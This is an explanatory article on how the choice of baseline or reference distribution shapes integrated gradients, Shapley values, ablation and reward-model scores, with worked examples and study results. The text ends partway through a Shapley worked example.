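# Baselines and Reference Points in Feature Attribution, Ablation and Reward Models

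## What a reference point is and where it enters

A reference point is the state, value or distribution against which researchers measure an effect when they explain or train AI models. They need one to show that a word swayed a model's answer, that an internal part of the model matters for a task, or that one reply is two points better than another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of one large family of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements between methods to mathematical choices, such as the choice of reference point, that users rarely see.

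The comparison itself has a simple form:

effect of a thing = outcome with the thing − outcome without it

The idea is much older than machine learning. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify it with the "method of difference", one of the philosopher John Stuart Mill's five rules for inferring causes. Psychologists call it the subtractive counterfactual, in which you take one fact out of a story and ask whether the ending changes. Covert and colleagues found 26 model explanation methods that work this way. The methods differ in which outcome they track (such as a prediction or the size of its error), how they combine the results of many removals into one score, and how they carry out the removal. The reference point is part of that last choice.

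The first half of the subtraction only requires running the model and recording the result. The second half is harder because most trained models return nothing unless every input has a number. If one of the inputs is a patient's blood sugar, it can't simply be left out. Some number has to go in, and a common choice is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use this example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* to show what can go wrong. If the model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, entering zero describes a patient in a fatal condition instead of marking the value as unknown.

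### Features, components and rewards

Feature attribution splits a model's output on one input into a contribution from each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a form. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, and the applicant wants to know how much of that came from income and how much from existing debts. The absent state here is either a baseline input, which is a single input that stands for "no features present", or a reference distribution, from which the method draws replacement values. Integrated gradients uses a baseline input, while Shapley values usually use a reference distribution. For the applicant, the absent state might be a form full of zeros, the average applicant, or a group of past applicants who got loans. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, hold that the person asking should choose among these deliberately, since each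 corresponds to a different question of the form "why this result rather than that one?"

In ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one component inside the model, such as a single neuron or a whole layer, and measures how much worse the model does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, treat a component as removed when its replacement carries no information about the current input. Zero, the component's average output and its output on an unrelated input all meet this condition, but they can give different results. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm: it can delete information that later parts of the model needed, which is what the researcher wants to measure, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Similarly, if a boiler's controller reads a dead temperature sensor as 0 degrees, cutting the sensor's wire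 shows how the boiler runs in a frost rather than how it runs without a temperature reading.

A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give a response a numerical score, which developers then use to train another model. Scoring does not involve removing anything, so the reference point is a response that scores exactly zero rather than an absent state. A score of 3 means 3 points above that response, but the training data cannot identify it because they record only preferences between two responses. The same is true of chess ratings, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as the original use of such scores. Adding 500 points to every player's rating does not change the forecast for any game. A developer who wants a meaningful zero has to supply it, for instance by subtracting the reward of a chosen reference response.

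*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components is one family of methods, because all three rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Reward models fall outside this family of methods, but they also involve subtracting a reference value that somebody has to choose.

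### Absence in games and absence in models

Much of the mathematics of attribution comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a gain among players who produced it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. When an employee stays home, the company actually operates without her, and the day's profit does not depend on an analyst's conventions. If nobody comes in, there is no profit, and the standard definition of a coalitional game, as in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), accordingly sets the value of the empty group at zero.

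Chen and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model has to be turned into a game of this sort. The analyst must stipulate what the model outputs when only some features are "present". *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning* (2022) raises the complication that the value of the empty group need not be zero. With every feature "absent", the model still returns a number, which depends on the values the analyst substituted for the features.

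The difficulty is easiest to see in images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain that a convolutional network, the long-standing design for image recognition, cannot take an image with missing pixels because it slides small filters across an unbroken grid. Analysts therefore paint the region black, but black is also the colour of many real objects. In medical images, the absence that matters to a doctor is the absence of disease. A blank image may get a low score for "tumour" without resembling a healthy scan, so *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a clinically normal version of the same scan as the reference.

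Zero is also an ordinary value for an activation, the number that a component passes on, and later components process it like any other. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, read from and write to one common channel. Zeroing a component that has nothing to do with the task can therefore still disrupt later components that are involved in it. A reward has no input or component to remove, and zero is just a point on its scale.

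Most models cannot take an input with a feature truly absent, but some can. A language model can run on a sentence after a word is deleted. Jain and colleagues point out that vision transformers allow something similar, because they handle an image as a set of patches and the analyst can drop the unwanted ones without replacing them. Deletion is not necessarily neutral, however, since removing "not" from "not good" leaves an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning.

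### What a change of reference point can do

When nothing naturally counts as absence, analysts may reasonably choose different stand-ins for it. Sometimes the choice makes no difference, and sometimes it reverses the conclusion.

A change of reference point can cancel out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Adding 100 to both scores therefore doesn't change the prediction.

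A reference point can shift every score by the same amount. Suppose three replies to one question have rewards of 7, 5 and 4. Subtracting a reference response's reward of 5 gives 2, 0 and −1. The order stays the same, but a rule such as "discard anything below zero", which kept all three replies before, now discards the third. For much the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

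The choice of reference point can also redistribute credit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that makes a prediction from a person's height, weight and gender, with zero standing in for a missing feature. If the model codes "male" as 0, being male receives a credit of 0. If an equivalent model codes "male" as 1, being male receives −10. Both models make the same predictions, but zero means "a man" in the first and "a woman" in the second, so being male appears to count against a man only in the second.

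Redistribution is the troublesome outcome because it changes which features look important, not just the scale of their scores. It can happen without an unusual coding scheme. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports attributions for a neural network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. Two baselines gave different attributions, although the network and the method were the same. A variable may look important only because its current value is far from the chosen baseline. Both attributions can be seen as correct answers to different questions, but that doesn't help a reader who sees only one and isn't told which question it answers.

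Which of the three outcomes occurs depends on the method and on how people use its scores, so integrated gradients, Shapley values, ablation and reward models each need a separate answer.

### Off-distribution inputs

A stand-in for absence can also mislead by being off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Training makes a model's outputs good on that data. The model still returns a number for an off-distribution input, but nothing in training makes that number sensible. Suppose an analyst blacks out part of a photograph and the score for "dog" falls. The analyst can't tell from the fall alone whether the hidden part showed the dog or whether any black square would have disrupted the model in the same way.

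Jain and colleagues showed in 2022 that blacking out parts of an image can badly distort a model's predictions. They blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph in three ways, choosing the most relevant patches, the least relevant or random ones. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, got the image wrong every time, with answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", which are reasonable descriptions of a picture full of black squares. A vision transformer with the patches dropped instead mostly kept its original answer or moved to something close, such as "sea slug". Across many images, ResNet-50's answers drifted towards a few classes of the same kind as the puzzles, including mazes and cartons, and once a quarter of an image was black, they were largely unrelated to its content. The problem also affected explanations from LIME, a popular method that scores regions of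 an image by switching them on and off. The team ran LIME with eight different colours for "off", and for ResNet-50 the explanations from any two colours agreed hardly more than random ones would.

The problem persists in newer models and extends beyond images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", then switches to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, though the tumour is still visible. Because the patches were blacked out rather than dropped, the network's design gave no protection. They tested medical models for images, text and tables, and found that it helps to leave the model unchanged and fit a simple linear correction to its output scores, so that its answers on masked inputs match its answers on the originals. This often worked as well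 as retraining the model. The correction is useful and takes little compute, but it is fitted to reproduce the original answer whether or not the masked region contained the evidence. It can remove a general bias towards "healthy" but can't show how the model would respond if the masked features were truly absent.

The same problem arises inside a model, where it is harder to spot because people can't tell by looking that an activation is abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short proof that mixing two normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r. Take one state at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and one at the top, (0, r), and build a new state from the first coordinate of the right-hand state and the second coordinate of the top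 one. The result, (r, r), is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, even though the model normally produces each coordinate value. The researchers also measured three common kinds of intervention in real networks, and all three pushed activations away from the natural range.

A state outside the normal range is not always a problem. Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless if the direction the state moved in does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. A researcher may then get exactly the predicted answer but credit the wrong mechanism. The distinction also depends on the claim being made, since a departure that doesn't change the final output may still undermine a claim about the intermediate steps.

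In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones was a poor way to catch the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen could tell whether each of about 1.4 million interventions had relied on one. They then tested how well two standard distance measures could pick out the interventions that produced the expected answer through a planted pathway from those that produced it without one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, and never above 0.62 on any task. The interventions that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

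Planted pathways show what could go unnoticed, but they don't measure how often that happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a grammar task when they deliberately barred the search procedure from the model's genuine mechanism. The low counts may be underestimates, because their check tests neurons one at a time and was unreliable on planted pathways where each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

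## The baseline input in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that measures every contribution against a single baseline input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to fix a problem with a simpler method, which scores each feature by the model's gradient at the input. The gradient contains one slope per feature, which is how fast the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. In a linear model, a feature's slope times its value is exactly what it adds to the output, but in a neural network, the slope at the input can be zero even for a feature that the output depends on heavily.

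*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature no importance, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The outputs of image classifiers flatten in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tracks the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, as a black image changes step by step into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradients at the finished photograph are measured where the output is nearly flat.

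### From slopes to contributions

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of the model's output F (usually its score for one class) along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The points on this line are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3, for example, every feature has moved 30% of the way from its baseline value to its actual value.

When α grows by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα. The output changes by that movement times the slope for feature i at the current point, plus a similar term for every other feature. The contribution of feature i is the sum of its own terms over the whole line:

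IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

This is the feature's distance from its baseline value multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the line. In the one-feature example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

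Completeness, the property that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output at the point α on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of all the contributions. The proof requires F to be smooth enough for its slopes to be integrated, which is true of ordinary networks despite their kinks. It places no conditions on x′, so the contributions add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′) whether the baseline is a black image, random noise or a photograph of something else.

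In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total of the attributions within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with this difference and adding points if the two disagree. This is a good check on the approximation, but it can't reveal a bad baseline, because with enough points the two agree for any baseline.

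### What the baseline has to satisfy

Sundararajan and colleagues required a baseline's output to be near zero, so that the contributions add up to the prediction itself and a user can read them without thinking about the baseline. They also required the baseline to carry no signal, because an input that carries signal can still score zero. For example, a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can score zero for "elephant", but if it is used as the baseline, the contributions may partly reflect oddities of that picture. For object recognition, they recommended a black image. They wrote that random noise also contains no objects, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

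A very small model shows how much freedom the near-zero rule leaves. Take f = x₁ × x₂, the area of a rectangle, with width 2 and height 3. The slope for the width is the height and the slope for the height is the width. Both change evenly along the line, so each average slope is simply the midpoint between the baseline value and the actual value. For a baseline (a, b), the contributions are

- width: (2 − a) × (3 + b)/2
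- height: (3 − b) × (2 + a)/2

This is the two-feature case of a formula that Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derived for products of any number of features. Three baselines give three different splits:

| Baseline (width, height) | Output at baseline | Credit to width | Credit to height | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
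| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three baselines have an output of 0, and the attributions total 6 in each case. The baseline (0, 3) is a line of full height and no width, so widening it creates all of the area. With (1, 0), half of the width is already in place, and the height receives three quarters of the credit. The no-signal rule presumably favours (0, 0), but only because zero width and zero height mean there is no rectangle.

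The axioms behind integrated gradients don't narrow the choice of baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) argued that, among methods that add up slopes along a path, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives interchangeable features equal credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and proves four replacement results. One of them combines completeness and linearity with a rule that a feature the function ignores gets no credit, and with a condition on how symmetric features compare. These theorems single out a formula for a given x′, and all three rows of the table come from that formula.

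### Blindness to the baseline value

Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a feature at its baseline value gets a contribution of zero, however large the gradient. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee extend their blood-sugar example to a patient who has a reading of 0 and whom the model correctly predicts to be in grave danger. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes none of that prediction to blood sugar.

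With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels in an image no attribution, so the article's attribution map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. With the black baseline, a dark grey pixel also gets less attribution than a white one for the same average slope, because it is closer to black. This may partly explain why the article's map for a goldfinch highlights the green background.

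Integrated gradients correctly gives zero attribution to a feature that is the same in the baseline and the input. Such a feature cannot explain a difference between their outputs, and a method should not mark missing features as important. But the zero misleads readers who take it to mean that the model did not use the feature. They can easily make this mistake without knowing which feature value always gets zero attribution, because a baseline of zero can mean different things in different pipelines. As *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out, zero stands for the average state once a developer has standardised the inputs. The same default baseline therefore gives zero attribution to black pixels in one model and to average temperatures in another.

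### Other single baselines

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compare several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline, and each has a fault. The most direct is the maximum distance baseline, which sets every pixel to whichever end of its valid range is farther from its original value. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, so none automatically gets zero attribution. But the baseline resembles a harsh negative of the photograph and keeps much of its information, so it represents "no features present" poorly.

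A blurred copy of the input better matches the everyday idea of missing visual information. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which hardly changes pixels in smooth areas. With this baseline, integrated gradients therefore assigns low attributions to clear sky or plain fur and higher ones to edges and fine texture, regardless of what the model relied on.

A baseline of uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value, does not bias the map towards edges. However, some random values land close to the real pixel values, and those pixels get little credit, so the map has speckles that change with each draw. Gaussian noise centred on the input has the same problem. With a small spread, it also leaves the picture recognisable, and if the model's output is almost the same at the baseline as at the input, completeness means the contributions must add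 up to almost zero. With a very large spread, cut off at the valid pixel range, it becomes uniform noise.

The mean of the training data is a natural choice for tables of measurements. Sarpong and Commey note that it can be close to real data and still be highly atypical. For example, the average of many weather states may never occur in the atmosphere. A mean baseline also gives zero attribution to any feature at its average value, which may or may not be what the user wants.

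The choice of baseline has a large effect on the results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, ran ordinary integrated gradients on 500 photographs with three baselines and scored the maps on DiffID, which tests how well a map ranks pixels by importance. The score was 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. DiffID needs its own reference point to replace the pixels it removes, but a near doubling is hard to dismiss. The straight path from baseline to input accounts for part of the difference. When Kim and colleagues used a curved path that brings in the large structures of the image before the fine detail, the gap between the best and worst baseline shrank from 0.147 to 0.032. Black is still the default baseline. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients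 for Stable Feature Attribution*, used it for all the path methods they compared, citing standard practice.

### Averaging over many baselines

If every single baseline has a blind spot, an obvious remedy is to use many and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) does this with a method called expected gradients. Let D be a distribution of baselines. Averaging the integrated gradients formula over D gives

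EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

The method is simple to run because the integral over the line is now part of the average. A program draws one baseline and one value of α, computes the slopes at that point, multiplies them by the distances, and repeats. Completeness now means that the contributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over all the baselines in D. For a fixed number of samples, the total is less exact than with a single baseline, because the program samples images as well as points on a line.

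Averaging over many baselines lets a black pixel receive credit, since most of the baselines will have another colour in its place. But a feature can still receive too little credit if its value is close to its average across the baselines. In a linear model with slope wᵢ, the attribution is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and that average. A feature exactly at the average gets zero, because the contributions from baselines above and below it cancel out. In a nonlinear network, the cancellation is rarely exact, but features near the average can still lose credit.

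Expected gradients also has a link to SmoothGrad, an older method that adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting gradients. Suppose each baseline is the input plus Gaussian noise, x′ = x + ε. Then x − x′ = −ε, the point on the line is x + (1 − α)ε, and the two methods average these quantities:

- expected gradients: −εᵢ × [∂F/∂xᵢ at x + (1 − α)ε]
- SmoothGrad, in the version that multiplies by the image: (xᵢ + εᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at x + ε]

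(Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee print the first without its minus sign, which flips the sign of every contribution, but their maps look the same because they show absolute values.) Both methods average slopes at noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad uses only the fully noisy copies, while expected gradients also uses points between the image and those copies.

Expected gradients with a noisy copy of the image as its baseline has a similar formula to SmoothGrad, but it multiplies the slope by the noise alone, while SmoothGrad multiplies it by the noisy image. In a linear model the noise averages out to zero, so expected gradients gives every feature an attribution of zero, while SmoothGrad gives each feature its slope times its value. The maps can still look alike in trained image networks. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) reports that the two methods produced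 similar maps in most cases, with expected gradients better in some.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ask whether averaging over baselines only postpones the problem. It largely does, because the user must now choose a distribution instead of an input. In the rectangle example, weighting the three baselines equally credits the width with 3.5 and the height with 2.5, but other weights can give the width any credit between 1.5 and 6. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest drawing baselines from the training data. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution, so this adds no new assumption about what images look like. With this choice, the attributions explain why the input gets a different output from a typical training example.

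Baselines based on the training data, Gaussian noise and blur all gave maps that looked reasonable for the article's four photographs. The article then shows that a reasonable appearance is weak evidence that a map reflects what the network uses. In its test, a network was trained on handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the right answer, and it got over 99% correct. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the digits neatly and looked like a better explanation than expected gradients, which highlighted the corner. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

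### A case from particle physics

A distribution of baselines is easier to defend when the user already has a comparison in mind. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) studies a search for hypothetical heavy quarks at the Large Hadron Collider. A network had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced these quarks (the signal) from ten kinds of ordinary collision that leave similar traces (the background). Physicists want to know what sets the signal apart from the background, so background events are natural baselines.

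A vector of zeros is a poor baseline for this problem because some of the measured quantities cannot be zero, an angle of 0 is a particular direction rather than a missing one, and no real collision has zeros throughout. The team compared the zero vector with an average over about 200 background events, roughly 20 from each process, and with an average weighted towards the processes that are more common at the collider. For each baseline, they averaged each feature's contributions over 5,000 signal events and ranked the features.

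To test the rankings, the physicists retrained the network on only the top few features of each list. The lists from both background averages gave higher accuracy and better sensitivity to the signal than the list from the zero vector, until the lists reached about 15 features. Performance levelled off at about 12. The total sideways momentum of the collision products, the most obvious feature, ranked first with every baseline. But the zero baseline left missing energy and the momentum of the detected lepton out of the top features, though they expected both to be high in signal events.

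Like the zero vector, the plain background average ranked the masses of certain particle jets in the top five features, although these masses hardly separate signal from background. Only the weighted average ranked them much lower, and it performed slightly better overall. Retraining also has a limitation, because it shows which features are useful to a new network, and the original network may have used different ones. When the team removed features from the original network instead, they found no clear pattern, probably because many features carried overlapping information.

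### Baselines for text

A language model turns each word or word piece into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and integrated gradients follows a straight line between embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. No word has this vector, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. For their translation model, they zeroed every word but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence. Using the zero baseline, they also found that a model for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question because of a quirk in its training data.

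Their argument is less convincing for current models. Most of these rescale each word's embedding to a standard size before the first layer, so shrinking an embedding to a tenth of its length barely changes that layer's input. Much of the change from "no word" to "word" therefore happens very close to zero, where a sum over evenly spaced points can miss it.

Using the embedding of a real token as the baseline avoids an impossible input but brings in that token's meaning. Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and developers normally have the model ignore them, so padding that the model has to read in the middle of a sentence is off-distribution. Mask tokens are familiar to models trained to predict hidden words, but that training may lead the model to partly fill the gap from context. If the sentence is "the soup is ___ hot", the model may behave much as it would for "the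 soup is very hot", and an actual "very" would get little credit. Models trained only to predict the next word usually have no mask token. Whichever token an analyst chooses, the points between its embedding and that of a real word correspond to no word.

### Baselines inside the model

Researchers also use integrated gradients to attribute activations in one layer to activations in the layer before. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which was looking for modules inside networks, gives a reason to prefer the straight-line path here. A hidden layer's activations are the coordinates of a vector, and the same vector can be described in many coordinate systems. If one axis points exactly along the vector, that axis should get all the credit. The post argues that, among methods that satisfy the usual axioms, only the straight-line version does this.

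The post acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. The obvious options are zero and the average activation over a dataset, but a layer may not map either baseline for its input to the corresponding baseline for its output. Suppose an activation is −1 half the time and 1 half the time, and the next layer turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other values unchanged. The average input is 0, which the layer maps to 0, but the average output is 0.5. Contributions computed from the average input therefore add up to the output minus 0, not the output minus its average. Zero has the same problem with a sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5.

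One commenter on the post questioned the whole approach, seeing no reason to care about slopes at the baseline and no need for completeness. A reply argued that contributions without a fixed total hardly count as contributions. The disagreement matters for the choice of baseline because completeness ties every contribution to F(x′). A researcher who only wants to know which connections are strong could do without completeness, and the organisation gave it up when it combined results over many inputs.

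The baseline can also come from a second prompt. To study how a model handles grammatical number, a researcher might run it on "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinet", and measure how much higher it scores "are" than "is" for each. The line then runs from a layer's activations on the singular prompt to its activations on the plural one, and the contributions add up to the difference in that measure between the prompts. This removes the inconsistency between layers, because the model computes each layer's baseline from the one before. The method is still largely blind to whatever the two prompts share, such as the cabinet, which is useful here. But the result explains only this contrast. A component that matters equally for both prompts, perhaps one that finds the subject of the sentence, may get no credit.

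When integrated gradients follows a line between two activations that the model actually produces, the points in between may still be off-distribution, and the method gives the gradients at all points equal weight.

### Moving the path into the space of predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) avoids choosing a baseline input. It instead defines "no information" as a reference prediction that gives every class the same probability. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, that is 0.1% each.

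The method starts from the input and works backwards to a baseline. It takes the square root of each predicted probability, which turns any prediction into a point on a sphere, and draws the shortest arc from the model's prediction for the input to the uniform prediction. It marks waypoints along the arc, then changes the image in small steps so that the model's prediction follows them. Limits on the step size and a preference for smooth changes keep the images from changing abruptly or becoming speckled. The method then adds up gradients along this sequence of images, as ordinary integrated gradients does along a straight line. The last image in the sequence is the baseline, which is different for every input.

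Martino and Tschiatschek tested the method on six image classifiers. The results for two of them, next to ordinary integrated gradients (IG) and BlurIG, a variant whose path gradually blurs the image, were:

| Measure | Classifier | IG | BlurIG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude match, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.761 |
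| Magnitude match, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.264 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.485 | 0.386 | 0.444 |
| Pixel ranking, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| Pixel ranking, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.271 | 0.174 | 0.240 |

FRInGe beat ordinary integrated gradients in every comparison. Its clearest advantage was in the magnitude scores, which measure whether the sizes of the contributions match the changes in the model's confidence as pixels are restored or removed. For five of the six classifiers, its average score on the insertion version was better than that of any existing method tested. BlurIG ranked pixels better, but the tests removed pixels by blurring them, which may have favoured it.

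A confusing picture full of objects might also produce a uniform prediction, so such a prediction doesn't guarantee that features are absent. Searching for an image with a prescribed output comes close to creating the artificial baselines that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about in 2017, which is partly why the method includes smoothness terms. The path also doesn't always reach a uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek measured the remaining gap on a scale from 0, a perfectly uniform prediction, to about 6.9, complete certainty in one class. With no limit on image changes, the average gap was 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.4 for ResNet-50, and adding the limit tended to widen it. The contributions sum to the difference between the predictions for the original image and the image actually reached, so for ResNet-50 the comparison is with a prediction that still favours some classes.

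The method is also slower than integrated gradients with 300 steps, taking 4.7 to 22.3 times as long. On ResNet-152, one image took 319 seconds instead of 15.

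## The reference distribution in Shapley values

Shapley values are also widely used to attribute a model's output to its input features. They switch features on one at a time, each in a single step, and average the results over every possible order, whereas integrated gradients moves all the features together along a line. Features that are still off usually take their values from a reference distribution. Researchers have long disputed how to draw these values, because the choice determines what the attributions mean.

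### The formula and its uniqueness theorem

The formula comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. It needs a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every group S of features. For a model with M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds when it joins S. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write the formula out for three players in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Player 1 receives a third of what it adds on its own, a sixth of what it adds to player 2, a sixth of what it adds to player 3, and a third of what it adds to both together.

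Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is the completeness property.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

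The theorem takes v as given, and none of its four conditions refers to a model, so the analyst still has to choose v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists many methods that choose v differently and get very different results. It argues that these differences make the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to prefer any one method.

### Three value functions

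Most methods use one of three value functions. Let x be the input to explain, f the model and D the reference distribution.

- Fixed baseline: v(S) is the output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their values from a single baseline input x′.
- Marginal (also called interventional): v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest come from random draws from D, whatever the values in S are.
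- Conditional (also called observational): v(S) is the average output over those members of D that share x's values for the features in S.

Suppose a loan applicant earns 20,000 a year and the debts field is missing. The fixed-baseline version fills in one fixed number, perhaps zero. The marginal version fills in the debts of randomly chosen past applicants, including some who earn millions. The conditional version uses only the debts of past applicants who also earn 20,000.

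The marginal version is the average of the fixed-baseline version over many baselines, much as expected gradients averages integrated gradients. The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are statistically independent, because knowing one feature then gives no information about the others. Sundararajan and Najmi note that if the model is also linear, a fixed baseline at the average of each feature gives the same result. For a linear model, the marginal version always gives a feature its slope times its distance from the average, so it agrees with the fixed-baseline version at that baseline even if the features are correlated.

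For the same D, the marginal and conditional contributions both add up to f(x) minus the average output, so switching between them only redistributes credit. This holds when the marginal method takes all missing features from the same row of data, but the totals can differ when it takes each feature from a different row. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of f = x₁ × x₂, where both features are 0 in half of the data and both are 1 in the other half. Drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing each feature separately gives 0.25. At the point (1, 1), the contributions therefore add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

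Sundararajan and Najmi favour the fixed-baseline version and prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of conditions, stated for the model itself. As with integrated gradients, the proof does not determine which baseline to use. Fixed-baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when they share a baseline. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley contributions are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

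### A worked example

Suppose a model returns its first feature and ignores its second, so f = x₁. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The input is (2, 2), so the output is 2.

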